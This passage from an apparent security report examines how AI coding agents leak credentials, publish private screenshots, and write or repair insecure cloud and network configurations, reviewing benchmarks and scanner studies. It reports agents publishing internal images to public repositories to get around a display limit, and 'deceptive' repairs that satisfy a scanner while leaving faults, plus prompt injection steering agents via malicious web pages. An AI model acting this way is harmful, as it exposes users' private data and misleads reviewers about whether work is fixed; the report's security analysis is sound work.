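PGPASSWORD=t7Kq29vLmXe4 psql -h db.shop.internal -U shop_web orders
PGPASSWORD="$SHOP_DB_PASSWORD" psql -h db.shop.internal -U shop_web orders
```

The shell fills in the value only when it runs the second command, so a saved copy of the command contains only the variable's name. In step 2, the agent could have printed the names of the settings without their values. A careful model could have done the whole repair without seeing the password, unless the password itself was the problem.

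Stopping before step 5 doesn't make the copies safe. Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 011*, reports the security company SpyCloud's finding that malware called Aoki collects the folders where Claude Code, Codex and other AI tools store their sessions.

The software around a model can also leak secrets that the model never read. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* describes a test of Grok Build, xAI's coding agent. A researcher put a made-up API key and database password in a `.env` file and found both, unredacted, in data the agent was uploading to cloud storage. Grok Build was copying developers' entire repositories, so a more careful model would not have prevented the leak.

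Users can block some of these routes. Anthropic gives example settings for Claude Code that stop it from reading `.env` files and a folder called `secrets`. But the web server has to read its own settings, including the password. If the agent starts the server and the server prints those settings, the password still enters the agent's context.

### Why printing becomes a leak

Programmers often look for faults by adding lines that print what a program is doing:

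```python
print("Connecting with", os.environ["SHOP_DB_PASSWORD"])
```

When the shop's owner runs this in a terminal, only the owner sees the password, and they already have it. When an agent runs it, the harness passes the line to the model, and the password can go wherever the rest of the context goes. The owner may never look at the output. If other people use the same agent session, one of them could ask for the password later.

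Some *skills*, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that teach an agent a particular job, handle credentials unsafely. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a public marketplace, as of 12 February 2026. They searched the instructions and code for risky handling of credentials, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran these in isolation with fake credentials, and three reviewers then judged the 1,427 that still looked suspicious. The reviewers found 1,708 separate issues in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, and classed 83 of those skills as malicious and 437 as careless.

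Debug printing accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues that Chen and colleagues counted as vulnerabilities, or 73.5%. That total excludes another 337 issues, which apparently belong to the malicious skills. The percentage is a share of issues, and the share of skills could differ because one careless script can print a key in a dozen places.

These issues also differ in seriousness. A printed key exposes a user's secret to their own agent, which may do no harm if the session stays private. A key written into a published skill exposes its author's account to everyone who downloads the skill. Chen and colleagues found 107 skills with keys written into them. The developers fixed 91.6% of these after being told, but removed keys remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies of a repository. About 72% of the hard-coded cases showed signs that an AI tool had helped write them, but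 this would count against the tools only if the share were lower among other skills.

In 76.3% of cases, finding the problem required reading the instructions and the code together. A script that prints a key looks like ordinary debugging, and an instruction to run the script and report its output looks harmless too. A model that writes a skill therefore needs to know that another model will read the output, which rarely mattered for the security of older programs.

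### Commands that Claude Code saved

In November 2026, Apiiro, a company that sells software security products, reported finding passwords and keys in a file that Claude Code creates. By default, Claude Code asks before it runs most commands. The first time a user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" for a command, the tool creates `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project and records the approval there, according to Anthropic's documentation. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) explains that the saved rule is either a pattern, such as any command beginning with `npm test`, or the exact command. If the shop's owner chose this option for a command with the password typed out, and the tool saved the exact command, the file would contain the password.

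Apiiro searched public GitHub from 1 to 3 November and found 104,185 copies of the file. About 1.1% contained at least one secret. Accounts of the total differ because Apiiro counted both files and secrets, and looked in several places:

| Where Apiiro looked | Extent | Different secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Current copies of the file | 1,122 files | 1,379 |
| Older versions of the file only | 509 repositories | 734 |
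| Shared settings files and saved agent transcripts | Not given as one figure | 426, by subtraction |
| All of these | 1,994 repositories | 2,539 |

InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets in the settings files and 1,160 elsewhere. These add up to 2,282, which is less than Apiiro's total of 2,539. The totals differ because 1,122 is the number of files, and replacing it with 1,379 gives Apiiro's total.

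Apiiro counted a value as a secret if it either had a known key format or was a password or token next to a public server's address, and an AI reviewer agreed. Apiiro didn't test any of the secrets, but one company it notified confirmed that its key was live. More than a third of the 1,379 secrets would open a database directly. The 1.1% figure covers only files that were already public, so it doesn't show how many developers have a password in a private copy.

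To keep the settings file private, Claude Code adds it to a list of files for git to ignore. But that list applies to one user on one computer and isn't copied with the project, and it has no effect on a file that git already tracks. KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026), a German news report, says that the tool's instructions to the model about commits warn against including `.env` but don't mention this settings file. According to Apiiro, Claude Code was the only one of 16 coding agents that saved full commands in a project file by default.

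Whether a leak is the model's fault or the tool's depends partly on whether a more careful model would have prevented it in the same software. Here, Claude Code is plainly at fault for saving the password. Apiiro got the same behaviour with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and KIberblick concludes that the problem lies in how Claude Code stores approvals, not in the model. That seems right about the saved file, but the model contributed by writing out the password in the command it proposed. If it had used the variable's name, Claude Code would have had no password to save. Apiiro's trials don't show how often current models write out a password when they could use a variable.

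Who committed the files is in dispute. Apiiro traced 1,105 repositories and found that in 539 of them, a commit with Claude as co-author had changed the file. It infers that Claude often commits the file itself. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, replied that the exposed files "were manually created and checked in". Both could be partly right. A person may have added the file first, and the agent's later commits may then have included each new approval because git was already tracking the file. As with GitGuardian's figures for Claude Code commits, the co-author line doesn't show whether the person or the agent chose what to commit.

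Users had reported the problem four times since August 2025, and Reed cites Apiiro as saying that Anthropic answered none of the reports. In February 2026, ironPeak's *Leaking secrets from the claud* (2026) warned that agents' folders were collecting secrets and that developers were pushing them to GitHub. The security company Lakera then found the same file in packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 of roughly 46,500 packages contained the file. Of those settings files, 33 contained live credentials, about one in 13.

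Cherny said on 7 November that Claude Code had not been removing secrets from saved commands and that the team was considering a basic secret scan. Such a scan would miss some secrets. Two widely used scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, flagged 564 and 643 of Apiiro's 1,122 files, and both missed 215 of them. These tools look mainly for keys with a recognisable format, but a password after `PGPASSWORD=` can be any word. Claude Code would not need to recognise the secret if it saved only the pattern of a command or refused to save commands that set a password.

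### Screenshots that agents published

The model's judgement played a larger part in a leak that the security company Glow reported on 29 September 2026. Glow's *PixelLeak* describes more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had published on GitHub through their agents. Most of the developers had made a routine request to change how a screen looked and attach before-and-after pictures for reviewers. GitHub's image upload works in a web browser, but the agents used a command-line tool that lacked this feature, so they put the pictures in a public repository and linked to them.

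At one manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, the screenshots included a utility company's billing records. Screenshots can also show passwords and keys, and Glow advises affected companies to replace any that are legible. Ordinary secret scanners won't find them because they read only text. In 93% of cases, the screenshots were in a repository under an employee's own username, so a company that checked only its own GitHub account would miss them.

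Glow repeated the task in its lab with Claude Code and the model Opus 5, asking for a new header colour in a Minesweeper game. The agent reasoned that GitHub "cannot render images from a private repo" in the description of a change, because the service that fetches the images does so anonymously. It then created a public repository for them. The model had worked out that the images would appear only if strangers could fetch them, but it treated this as a display problem and failed to notice that it mattered for privacy. A more careful model could have told the user that it had no private way to attach the images.

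The surrounding software made this mistake more likely. Glow found that people at about a third of the affected organisations were using gitshot, an open-source program that posts review pictures publicly. At several large companies, the agent had found the program by itself. At one software vendor, over a dozen agents turned the workaround into a skill, a standing instruction, within a week and used it on every task, publishing more than a thousand screenshots and recordings. Glow calls the Opus 5 reasoning representative, but it doesn't report how often agents publish pictures instead of asking, so the evidence can't be used to compare models.

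Apiiro and Glow both stand to gain if companies worry about their agents. Their accounts of the causes are easier to trust than their totals, because Anthropic's documentation confirms that Claude Code saves approvals in the file, and anyone with a GitHub account can repeat Glow's experiment.

### Keeping the value away from the model

Better judgement would prevent some of these leaks, and fixes to the tools would prevent others. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, argue for a design that needs neither to protect the secret's value. A model doesn't need the key to decide which service to call or what to ask for. Once a key enters the context, it may be copied into the conversation history, logs, generated code and error messages, and nobody can be sure of finding every copy. If the key stays out of both the context and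 the machine that runs the agent's code, most of those places never receive it, however badly the model behaves.

A user can store a key in a *vault*, a separate service, along with the address of the one service that may receive it. The agent gets only a *handle*, a name such as `shop-payments`. When the agent's code sends a request to the permitted address, the vault adds the key to the outgoing request, where the code can't read it. A saved command or transcript then contains the handle, which is useless to an outsider. An environment variable also keeps the key out of the typed command, but any program the agent runs can print it.

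Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI and tested their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. They ran code in the isolated environment that the product provides for agents, gave it one handle in each of two experiments, and fixed the expected result of each probe in advance. All 16 security probes came out as expected:

- A request to GitHub succeeded as a logged-in user, although the code contained no key.
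- The key did not appear in the environment variables, in 12 common file locations or in the request as the code could see it.
- Three websites that send back whatever they receive returned no key, so the vault was not attaching it to requests for those addresses.
- OpenAI's service rejected a request for lack of a key while the GitHub handle was active.
- Two addresses from which cloud machines can normally fetch their own credentials did not respond.

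A call to FRED, a source of US economic data, failed because the vault had put the key in a request header, while FRED expects it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but an agent that can't see how the vault sends a key would have trouble diagnosing the failure. It would have the same trouble with a key that was missing a character. Somebody has to set up each service correctly by hand, which is more work than pasting a key into a file. Corvic's version also adds keys only to web requests, so the shop's database, which takes its password another way, would need a different go-between.

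The test was small, and it examined the barrier more than the agents behind it. Kenney and colleagues did not try redirects from a permitted address to another one, or a permitted service that an attacker controlled. They also didn't run a standard set of *prompt injection* attacks, in which an agent reads text containing instructions meant to take it over. They name running these attacks as the most valuable next experiment.

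A vault can't prevent misuse of the handle. If the shop's payment key allows refunds, an agent with the handle can refund every order without ever seeing the key, either by mistake or because it followed instructions on a malicious web page. The attacker can't steal the key and use it later, but the handle works for as long as the agent does what the attacker wants. Kenney and colleagues scored the risks from 1 to 25 by their own judgement. The vault lowered the score for prompt injection from 25 to 12, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. They conclude that a system outside the model must still check each action, and that the key should permit as little as possible.

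Secrets can also arrive by routes the vault doesn't control. For example, a service may return one when the agent asks for a new access token. Users can also still paste a key into the chat, a risk that Kenney and colleagues score at 25 without the vault and 4 with it. The lower score depends on people using the vault once they have it, and Kenney and colleagues also recommend detecting and blocking pasted keys. A vault would have made no difference in the screenshot cases, because the agents published the pictures with access they already had.

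## Security settings in generated cloud infrastructure

Keeping the database password out of the shop's code helps less if the file that creates the database also opens it to the internet. An agent that deploys the shop would probably write that file for Terraform, the most widely used infrastructure-as-code tool. A Terraform file declares *resources*, such as a server, a database or a storage bucket, and gives each one its settings. Part of the shop's file might look like this:

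```hcl
resource "aws_db_instance" "shop" {
  engine              = "postgres"
  publicly_accessible = true
  storage_encrypted   = false
}
```

The last two settings are security decisions, each written as a single word, and a program can check them easily. A *policy scanner* compares code or configuration with fixed security rules without running it. Researchers often use Checkov, Trivy and KICS. Most of the evidence about generated infrastructure comes from these scanners, so its value depends on what their findings mean.

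### What a finding can mean

A scanner reports `publicly_accessible = true` in the same way whatever the reason for it. If the owner asked for a public database in order to connect from home, the model followed the request and should be judged on whether it gave a warning or suggested something safer. If the owner typed only "deploy the shop", the model chose the setting itself and has a bad default. If the database holds only made-up customer records, the setting breaks a rule but harms nobody.

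Scanners' encryption rules often flag harmless settings. *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* (2023) points out that weak encryption on the cloud provider's side matters less if users encrypt their data before sending it. A scanner that reads only the infrastructure file cannot detect whether users have done this.

A file can also satisfy a scanner's rule and leave the application unprotected. Checkov's rules require every application on Kubernetes to have a network policy, which limits the traffic the application can send and receive. But *Analyzing and Mitigating (with LLMs) the Security Misconfigurations of Helm Charts* (2024) found that Checkov checks only that a policy exists, so the policy could belong to a different part of the system and have no effect on the application. Scanners also miss simple mistakes. *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration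 Scanners* (2026) ran ten scanners on files with planted faults and found that Checkov covered 38.0% of the security recommendations tested, while KICS covered 54.4%.

### Counting broken rules

*IaC-Eval*, the first large benchmark in this area, was published in 2024. It tested whether a generated Terraform file created what the request described, but not whether the file was secure. GPT-4 succeeded on its first attempt at 19.36% of the 458 tasks, compared with 86.6% on a set of Python problems.

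*Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code* (Hase, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them small models from 2025, on the same 458 tasks. Each model had up to five attempts to produce a valid file, which Checkov then scanned. The files typically broke five to fifteen rules each. Checkov classes about 70% of these failures as low severity or informational, and none as critical.

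Totals like these can make a weak model look safe. GPT-5.1-codex-mini had 3,440 rule violations across all its files, while CodeLlama, a much older and smaller model, had 2,227. The newer model declared more resources, so it had more settings to get wrong. Checkov rated almost the same share of each model's violations as high severity, 7.4% for GPT-5.1-codex-mini and 7.1% for CodeLlama. Checkov also can't read files with serious syntax errors, so the totals leave out some of a weak model's worst work.

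Pass rates for whole files have the opposite problem, because a single failure fails the whole file. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) introduced DPIaC-Eval, a set of 153 tasks for CloudFormation, Amazon's infrastructure-as-code tool. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, wrote templates, which the researchers deployed in an empty AWS account. After each failure, the model received the error and tried again. On average, 24.6% of templates deployed on the first attempt and 74.8% within 15 attempts.

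Of the templates that deployed and had at least one applicable Checkov rule, only 8.4% passed every rule, although the models passed 75.3% of the individual checks. A template with a 75.3% chance of passing each of nine independent checks would pass all nine about 8% of the time. Real checks aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a moderate failure rate on individual checks can leave few templates that pass them all. The rounds of feedback covered only formatting, syntax and deployment errors. The models never received a security finding to correct, so the 8.4% doesn't measure how well they respond to one.

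Feedback of this kind could make files less safe. The most common error was a missing value, often the name of an existing network or login key that wasn't in the request. A missing value stops the deployment until somebody fills it in, but some models filled it with an arbitrary value. In DPIaC-Eval that usually caused another error. However, a made-up setting for which addresses may connect could deploy without error and allow connections from anywhere.

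### Generated files against human ones

People break scanner rules too, so counting only models' violations doesn't show whether using a model adds risk. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tried to measure the difference between models and people with GenIaC-SecBench, a benchmark from August 2026. Of its 100 deployment tasks, 60 need a single service and 40 need a whole system with networking, accounts and data storage. Shaw gave the tasks to 12 configurations of nine models from six companies. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 appear more than once because Shaw varied how they reasoned. All nine models are older than the strongest ones on sale in December 2026.

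The models produced 1,196 files, four short of the full set because some answers exceeded the maximum length. Shaw used Checkov, Trivy and KICS to scan all of them, along with 634 human-written templates from three public collections.

Shaw's main measure is *vulnerability density*, the number of findings from all three scanners divided by the number of resources the file declares. It counts broken rules whether or not an attacker could exploit them. A fault that all three scanners report is counted three times.

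Density depends heavily on file size. Among the human templates, it fell from 4.51 in files with one resource to 1.10 in files with twenty or more. One likely reason is that large files contain many minor parts that few rules apply to, such as the links between a network and its machines. The human templates declared 5.31 resources on average, while the generated files declared about 3 for simple tasks and about 50 for complex ones. Unless density is adjusted for size, the same model can look worse or better than the human templates. Claude Opus 4.6 had a median density of 4.00 on simple tasks and 0.68 on complex ones, while the human median was 1.00.

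Shaw therefore compared generated files only with human files of similar size:

| Resources in the file | Density of generated files, as a multiple of the human density |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 to 5 | 2.3 |
| 6 to 10 | 1.8 |
| 11 to 20 | 2.3 |
| 20 or more | 1.4 (not statistically significant) |

Across all sizes, every configuration had between 3.21 and 3.87 times the human density. Shaw concludes from this narrow range that choosing a different model would make little difference, and suggests that permissive settings in public training code are the cause. Shaw also warns that reviewers may be focusing on the wrong code, because a five-line storage bucket gets less attention than a large design but has a worse relative score.

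The result for the smallest files is also the least certain, because the program that counted resources worked badly on two formats. Generated CloudFormation files averaged 0.90 counted resources, although a working template must declare at least one, and Kubernetes files averaged 1.15. Undercounting resources makes the density too high. Shaw warns against comparing formats for this reason, but the size-matched comparison must include at least 43 files from these two formats, because it covers 999 generated files and only 956 of all the generated files are in other formats. Those files would have fallen mostly into the rows for small files and raised the multiples there by an unknown amount.

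The human templates are also an imperfect standard. They weren't written for Shaw's tasks, and many are published examples, which may be tidier or more minimal than what companies run. Only 27% to 35% of the files generated by the leading models had a valid structure, so many of the generated files would have failed before creating anything. The findings also vary a lot in importance, with Trivy and KICS rating about 18% of theirs as high or critical and half as low or informational. When three cloud-security practitioners judged whether a sample of the tasks posed a meaningful security decision, they agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

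More reasoning helped slightly. On simple tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 13.2% lower density with extended thinking, its built-in reasoning mode. Instructing it to think step by step with the mode off lowered density by only 1.3%, and GPT-5's high-effort setting lowered it by 10.2%, but either drop could be chance. Even with extended thinking on, Opus reasoned very little, typically using 29 tokens for a simple task and 151 for a complex one whose answer ran to more than 18,000. Extended thinking also requires a setting that makes answers more random, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning. After Shaw corrected for the number of comparisons between configurations, no difference between the three versions of Opus remained significant, and even a real 13% reduction would leave most of the gap.

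### What the prompts had asked for

In the first version of the paper, Shaw wrote that the prompts described only what the infrastructure should do. An outside researcher checked the released data and found that most of the prompts also specified a security setting, sometimes an unsafe one. For example, one prompt calls for a server with a public address and an open port for remote login. Shaw confirmed the error and sorted the prompts again. The researcher had sorted them independently, and the two agreed on 75 of the 100 prompts.

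| What the prompt asked for | Prompts, Shaw's count | Multiple of human density | Prompts, outside count | Multiple of human density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insecure setting | 52 | 3.72 | 49 | 3.73 |
| A protective setting | 33 | 2.39 | 41 | 3.38 |
| Neither | 15 | 4.01 | 10 | 2.50 |

Only the bottom row tests what a model does by default, as when the shop's owner types "deploy the shop". That row includes 149 files under one classification of the prompts and 103 under the other, and its result changes from 4.01 to 2.50 depending on which is used. Shaw accepts that the benchmark can't measure default behaviour. The models still broke more rules than the human templates when nobody had asked them to. With the insecure prompts removed, every configuration had at least 2.4 times the human density under both classifications. But the miscounted files affect these numbers too, so although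 the evidence supports a gap, its size is uncertain.

When a user does ask for something insecure, density is the wrong measure, because it gives the same score to a model that opens a port silently and one that opens it with a clear warning. Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026) also counted warnings in *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* They wrote 89 requests based on mistakes in real scripts, such as one to protect passwords with SHA1, an outdated method. They gave these to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now long out of date.

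| Result | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, asked for "secure" code | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash, asked for "secure" code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure, no warning | 75% | 44% | 56% | 34% |
| Fully secure | 7% | 17% | 7% | 8% |

The remaining answers were insecure but included a warning. Adding the word "secure" therefore produced many more warnings but only a few more secure scripts. The warnings are still useful, because these users had asked for the insecure setting and a warning lets them reconsider without overruling them. Firouzi and colleagues also found that GPT-4o could miss problems in its own script even after a user asked whether the script was secure. This report has no comparable figures for the models of late 2026, and the warning rate is the most important one to update.

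### Telling the model which settings to use

A company can put its security rules in the prompt. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, tested how much this helps, using 17 tasks from IaC-Eval about storage, encryption keys and private networks on AWS. Seven models wrote each file under three levels of instruction:

- The prompt did not mention security.
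- The prompt gave general guidelines, such as to encrypt data and block public access.
- The prompt named the scanner rules that applied and the settings they require.

Each model made 170 attempts at every level. Vargas and colleagues scanned only valid Terraform files and compared the levels on tasks for which the model had produced a valid file at all three. The table shows how many files had no findings, which for Trivy means none of medium severity or above.

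| Model | Scanner | No security instruction | General guidelines | Named rules | Share passing with named rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Checkov | 0 | 4 | 31 | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus | Trivy | 4 | 105 | 124 | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Checkov | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Trivy | 5 | 78 | 84 | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Checkov | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Trivy | 2 | 51 | 24 | 16.4% |

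The paper calls the first model Claude Opus 4, but the requests went to an endpoint named `claude-opus-4-5`, so it was probably the later Opus 4.5. The other four were small open models, and instructions hardly helped them. WizardCoder-33B wrote valid Terraform 77.8% of the time, but none of its 121 files passed Checkov, even when the instructions named the rules.

With no security instruction, almost nothing passed either scanner. General guidelines improved the Trivy results much more than general reminders improved results on the short programming tasks in CWEval, probably because the guidelines named measures that correspond to particular settings. A model told to encrypt a bucket only has to add the right setting, whereas a model told to make a function secure has to work out what could go wrong. The large models could evidently produce the settings but left them out unless the prompt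 mentioned them.

More detailed prompts didn't always produce better results. GPT-5.4's output passed Trivy 51 times with general guidelines but only 24 times with named rules. According to Vargas and colleagues, the detailed prompts led the model to build more elaborate setups, such as encrypted logs with their own keys, and Trivy could not resolve the references between their parts. Gemini produced fewer valid files as the instructions grew. A long list of rules also leaves few security problems for the model to identify without help.

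### Why two scanners disagree

Of the same 134 Claude files, 23.1% passed Checkov and 92.5% passed Trivy. A file had to have no findings to pass either scanner, so the difference comes from what each one checks for. Vargas and colleagues discarded Trivy's low-severity findings but counted every failure of Checkov's AWS rules. Every file that passed Checkov also passed Trivy, and another 93 passed only Trivy.

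Under the detailed instructions, the most common Checkov failure in the stricter count was a storage bucket that sends no notification when its contents change (583 cases). The next most common were buckets with no copy in another region (534) and private networks that keep no record of their traffic (229).

None of these faults would give an outsider access. The backup store can be private without sending notifications. A copy in a second region would protect the backups if the first region failed, but it costs money, and a business required to keep customer data in one place might have to do without it. Traffic records help after a break-in. Checkov would fail the file each time, even though an owner could reasonably decide against all three.

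Trivy's rules also leave things out, so its figure can't be taken as the true one. Both scanners examine settings one at a time or in small groups, so they can miss a path that crosses several rules, or a role with more permissions than its program needs. Neither percentage is the share of files that are safe to deploy. To use such a score, a team first has to choose the rules that matter for its own system, which requires local knowledge that the scanner lacks.

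### Sending the findings back

An agent can run a scanner, read the findings and correct its file. Vargas and colleagues allowed one round of this. GPT-5.4's pass rate on Trivy rose from 17.7% to 61.4%, and Claude's on Checkov rose from 8.5% to 20.8%. These rates cover all three levels of instruction, so they differ from those in the table above. Trivy's findings were easier to act on, perhaps because many concern one fault in one resource, while some Checkov rules require adding a new component.

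The percentages overstate the gains, because some files seem to have broken during the correction. Vargas and colleagues say the totals for Claude and Gemini are smaller because files that had passed both scanners needed no revision, but that can't explain WizardCoder's smaller total. None of its 397 valid files had passed Checkov, so all of them should have been revised, yet only 171 appear in the results. The missing files were presumably no longer valid Terraform. WizardCoder's pass rate on Trivy rose from 0.5% to 42.1% of the remaining files, or about 18% of the original 397.

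Further rounds of feedback help more. In *IaC-Guard-V*, Chauhan (2026), who also carried out the outside check of Shaw's prompts, gave models 50 faulty Terraform files from Checkov's own test collection. A repair succeeded if the file was readable, the original finding was gone and no new kind of finding had appeared. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired 46% of the files when told only to fix the security fault. When the prompt named the broken rule, it repaired 34%, possibly because it corrected the resource named in the finding and missed the same fault elsewhere in the file. It repaired 92% when given Checkov's results after each failure and up to three attempts. Llama 4 Maverick, a weaker open model, repaired 70% with this feedback, more than Opus did without it.

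One of Chauhan's examples shows why the second scan is necessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to fix a file that created servers with unencrypted disks. Instead, it stopped the servers from receiving public addresses and left the disks unencrypted. A reviewer skimming the change would see a tighter setting and might approve it. On the shop's web server, the same edit could have cut off customers without fixing the fault. Checkov reported that the disks were still unencrypted, and Sonnet fixed the problem on its second attempt.

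In this experiment, Checkov supplied the feedback and was also used to score the result, so the 92% measures success at satisfying Checkov. Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026), in *TerraProbe*, looked for repairs that satisfy the scanner but leave the danger in place. They call these repairs "deceptive" and report rates of 57% to 71%, depending on the model, among the real-world repairs they could examine fully. But each rate is based on 14 cases, and for their main model nine of the ten deceptive repairs concern a single rule, CKV2_AWS_11. Alsaid and colleagues describe it as a rule against overly broad permissions, while Vargas and colleagues list it as a rule about recording network traffic. If Vargas and colleagues are right, the reviewers judged those repairs against the wrong rule, and the rates provide little evidence of how common deceptive repairs are.

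Another of their results doesn't depend on that rule. They planted one known fault in each of 28 files and could compare 23 of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's repairs with the original plans. All 23 fixed the fault properly, but 10 introduced at least one new Checkov finding. A second scan would catch those findings, but not a repair that blocks the backup job from the shop's database, because Checkov has no rule requiring that connection.

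## Network layout and what can reach what

Often no single line in a configuration file shows whether the backup job can still reach the shop's database, or whether a stranger can. The answer depends on every rule that applies between the two machines. Hè (2026), in *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them*, explains that even the databases in which large operators record every device and link don't state such facts. They record that two routers share a connection, or that a device has a list of access rules, and the reader has to work out what can reach what.

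### Machines and arrows

One way to work out what can reach what is to draw the network as a graph. Each machine is a point, and so is the internet. Each rule that allows traffic is an arrow from the machine that may open a connection to the machine that accepts it. On Amazon's cloud, *security groups* define many of these arrows by listing the connections a machine may accept or make. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025) calls infrastructure code "inherently graph-shaped" for this reason. A *path* is a chain of arrows from one point to another, and a segment of the network is protected when no path leads into it from outside.

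If the backup job runs on its own machine, the shop has four arrows:

```
internet   -> web server
web server -> database
backup job -> database
backup job -> backup store
```

The backup store is protected, because its only incoming arrow starts at the backup job and no arrow leads to the backup job. The database is not protected in this strict sense, because a path from outside leads to it through the web server, and the shop can't take orders without that path. For the database, it is useful to ask whether the shop needs every path from outside.

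To follow a path in the graph, an intruder usually has to gain some control of each machine along the way and open the next connection from there, because traffic does not flow from one end to the other by itself. The graph shows how far an intruder could get, but not how hard each step would be.

People often confuse an open port with an exposed or reachable service. A port is a number that identifies a program on a machine, and it is open when a program is listening on it. A service is exposed when outsiders can connect to it directly, and reachable when any path leads to it. The shop's database has an open port, 5432, because otherwise nothing could use it. If the database refuses connections from the internet, it isn't exposed, but it is still reachable through the web server. Someone who tries port 5432 from home and gets no answer learns only that the database isn't exposed.

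### Two rules that open a path

Suppose the owner asks an agent for a way to fix the shop while travelling. The agent creates a maintenance machine with a web page for typing commands. A month later, the owner wants to repair the database from there too. The Terraform file now contains these two rules:

```hcl
resource "aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule" "maintenance_page" {
  security_group_id = aws_security_group.maintenance.id
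  cidr_ipv4         = "0.0.0.0/0"
  ip_protocol       = "tcp"
  from_port         = 443
  to_port           = 443
}

resource "aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule" "database_repairs" {
  security_group_id            = aws_security_group.database.id
  referenced_security_group_id = aws_security_group.maintenance.id
  ip_protocol                  = "tcp"
  from_port                    = 5432
  to_port                      = 5432
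}
```

The first rule lets any address open the maintenance page. The web server needs an identical rule for its own page. The second lets the database accept connections from one named group of machines, which is how a careful engineer would write it. Together they create a path from the internet through the maintenance machine to the database. This path is more dangerous than the one through the web server, which normally sends the database only the queries in its code. The maintenance page runs whatever its user types, so a stolen login or a flaw in the page would let a stranger open connections to the database.

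A scanner that reads one resource at a time finds nothing wrong with either rule. To find the path that the two rules create together, a program has to match the group that receives traffic in the first rule with the group that sends it in the second. Once every allowed connection is in one list, the program only has to mark each machine that the internet can reach, then each machine that those can reach, until it finds no more. Tools that do this are much older than coding agents. *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (2026) describes several, including MulVAL, which combines a network's layout with known software flaws to find routes through several machines.

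A model that writes the second rule therefore has to take into account that the maintenance machine already accepts connections from anywhere and that its page runs commands. It also has to check one step beyond the two machines in the request. The first rule may be in another file, or it may not be in any file if the owner added it by hand on the cloud provider's website.

### Checking a request against existing rules

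*NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026) tests whether models notice when a network operator's request, written in ordinary language, conflicts with a rule already in force. For example, the operator might ask to let engineers use a file server. The benchmark has 2,224 cases set in campus, company and wide-area networks, and 437 contain a conflict. In a direct conflict, one rule allows traffic that another blocks. A model can find an indirect conflict only by checking who belongs to a group or which equipment two streams of traffic share.

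Some of the results were:

| Checker | Conflicts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, plain request | 32% | 47% |
| GPT-4o-mini, shown similar solved cases | 58% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 57% | 5% |
| Random forest, an older machine-learning method | 6% | 16% |

After fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, GPT-4.1 seldom raised a false alarm when checking for conflicts but missed more than half of them. Zhang and colleagues don't report its results without fine-tuning, so the effect of fine-tuning is unclear. Fine-tuning was more clearly useful for turning a request into a structured rule. The paper gives the fine-tuned model's F1 score on that task as 0.86 in one place and 0.67 in another, but both are higher than the 0.57 of the best model without fine-tuning.

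The random forest relies on features that people chose by hand. The F1 score of a system built on a random forest fell from about 0.85 to 0.55 when the services and phrasing changed. The paper's abstract says language models missed 35% to 48% of conflicts (the false-negative rate), but the results section attributes that range to older systems. In the first experiment, the language models missed 32% to 58%.

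Zhang and colleagues conclude that even fine-tuned models struggle with indirect conflicts. They base this on a manual reading of the failures and give no separate rates for direct and indirect conflicts, so the size of the gap is unknown. In one failure, a rule blocks the student dormitories and a request allows a particular computer in one of them. The model misses the conflict because it doesn't identify the computer as being in a dormitory. In another, two requests name different machines, and the model treats them as unrelated although their traffic passes through the same equipment.

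Zhang and colleagues also fault models for ignoring link capacity, but their example is weak. One rule guarantees a group 40 megabits per second, another caps the same group at 60, and the link carries 50. The model accepts both rules, which the researchers count as a mistake. Yet the link can provide the guaranteed 40, and the cap doesn't reserve any bandwidth. If the benchmark labels other cases this way, some of its 90 bandwidth conflicts may not be actual conflicts.

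The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, also called NetInspector, gives the model six lookup tools. They return facts such as the members of a group or the route between two machines, and the model must look something up before it decides. The researchers compared this with a plain prompt and with a prompt that contained the raw network data. Each cell shows conflicts missed, out of 437, and then false alarms, out of 1,787 harmless requests:

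| Model | Plain prompt | Raw network data | Lookup tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 172 / 57 | 23 / 144 | 19 / 29 |
| GPT-5-mini | 133 / 5 | 49 / 68 | 53 / 24 |
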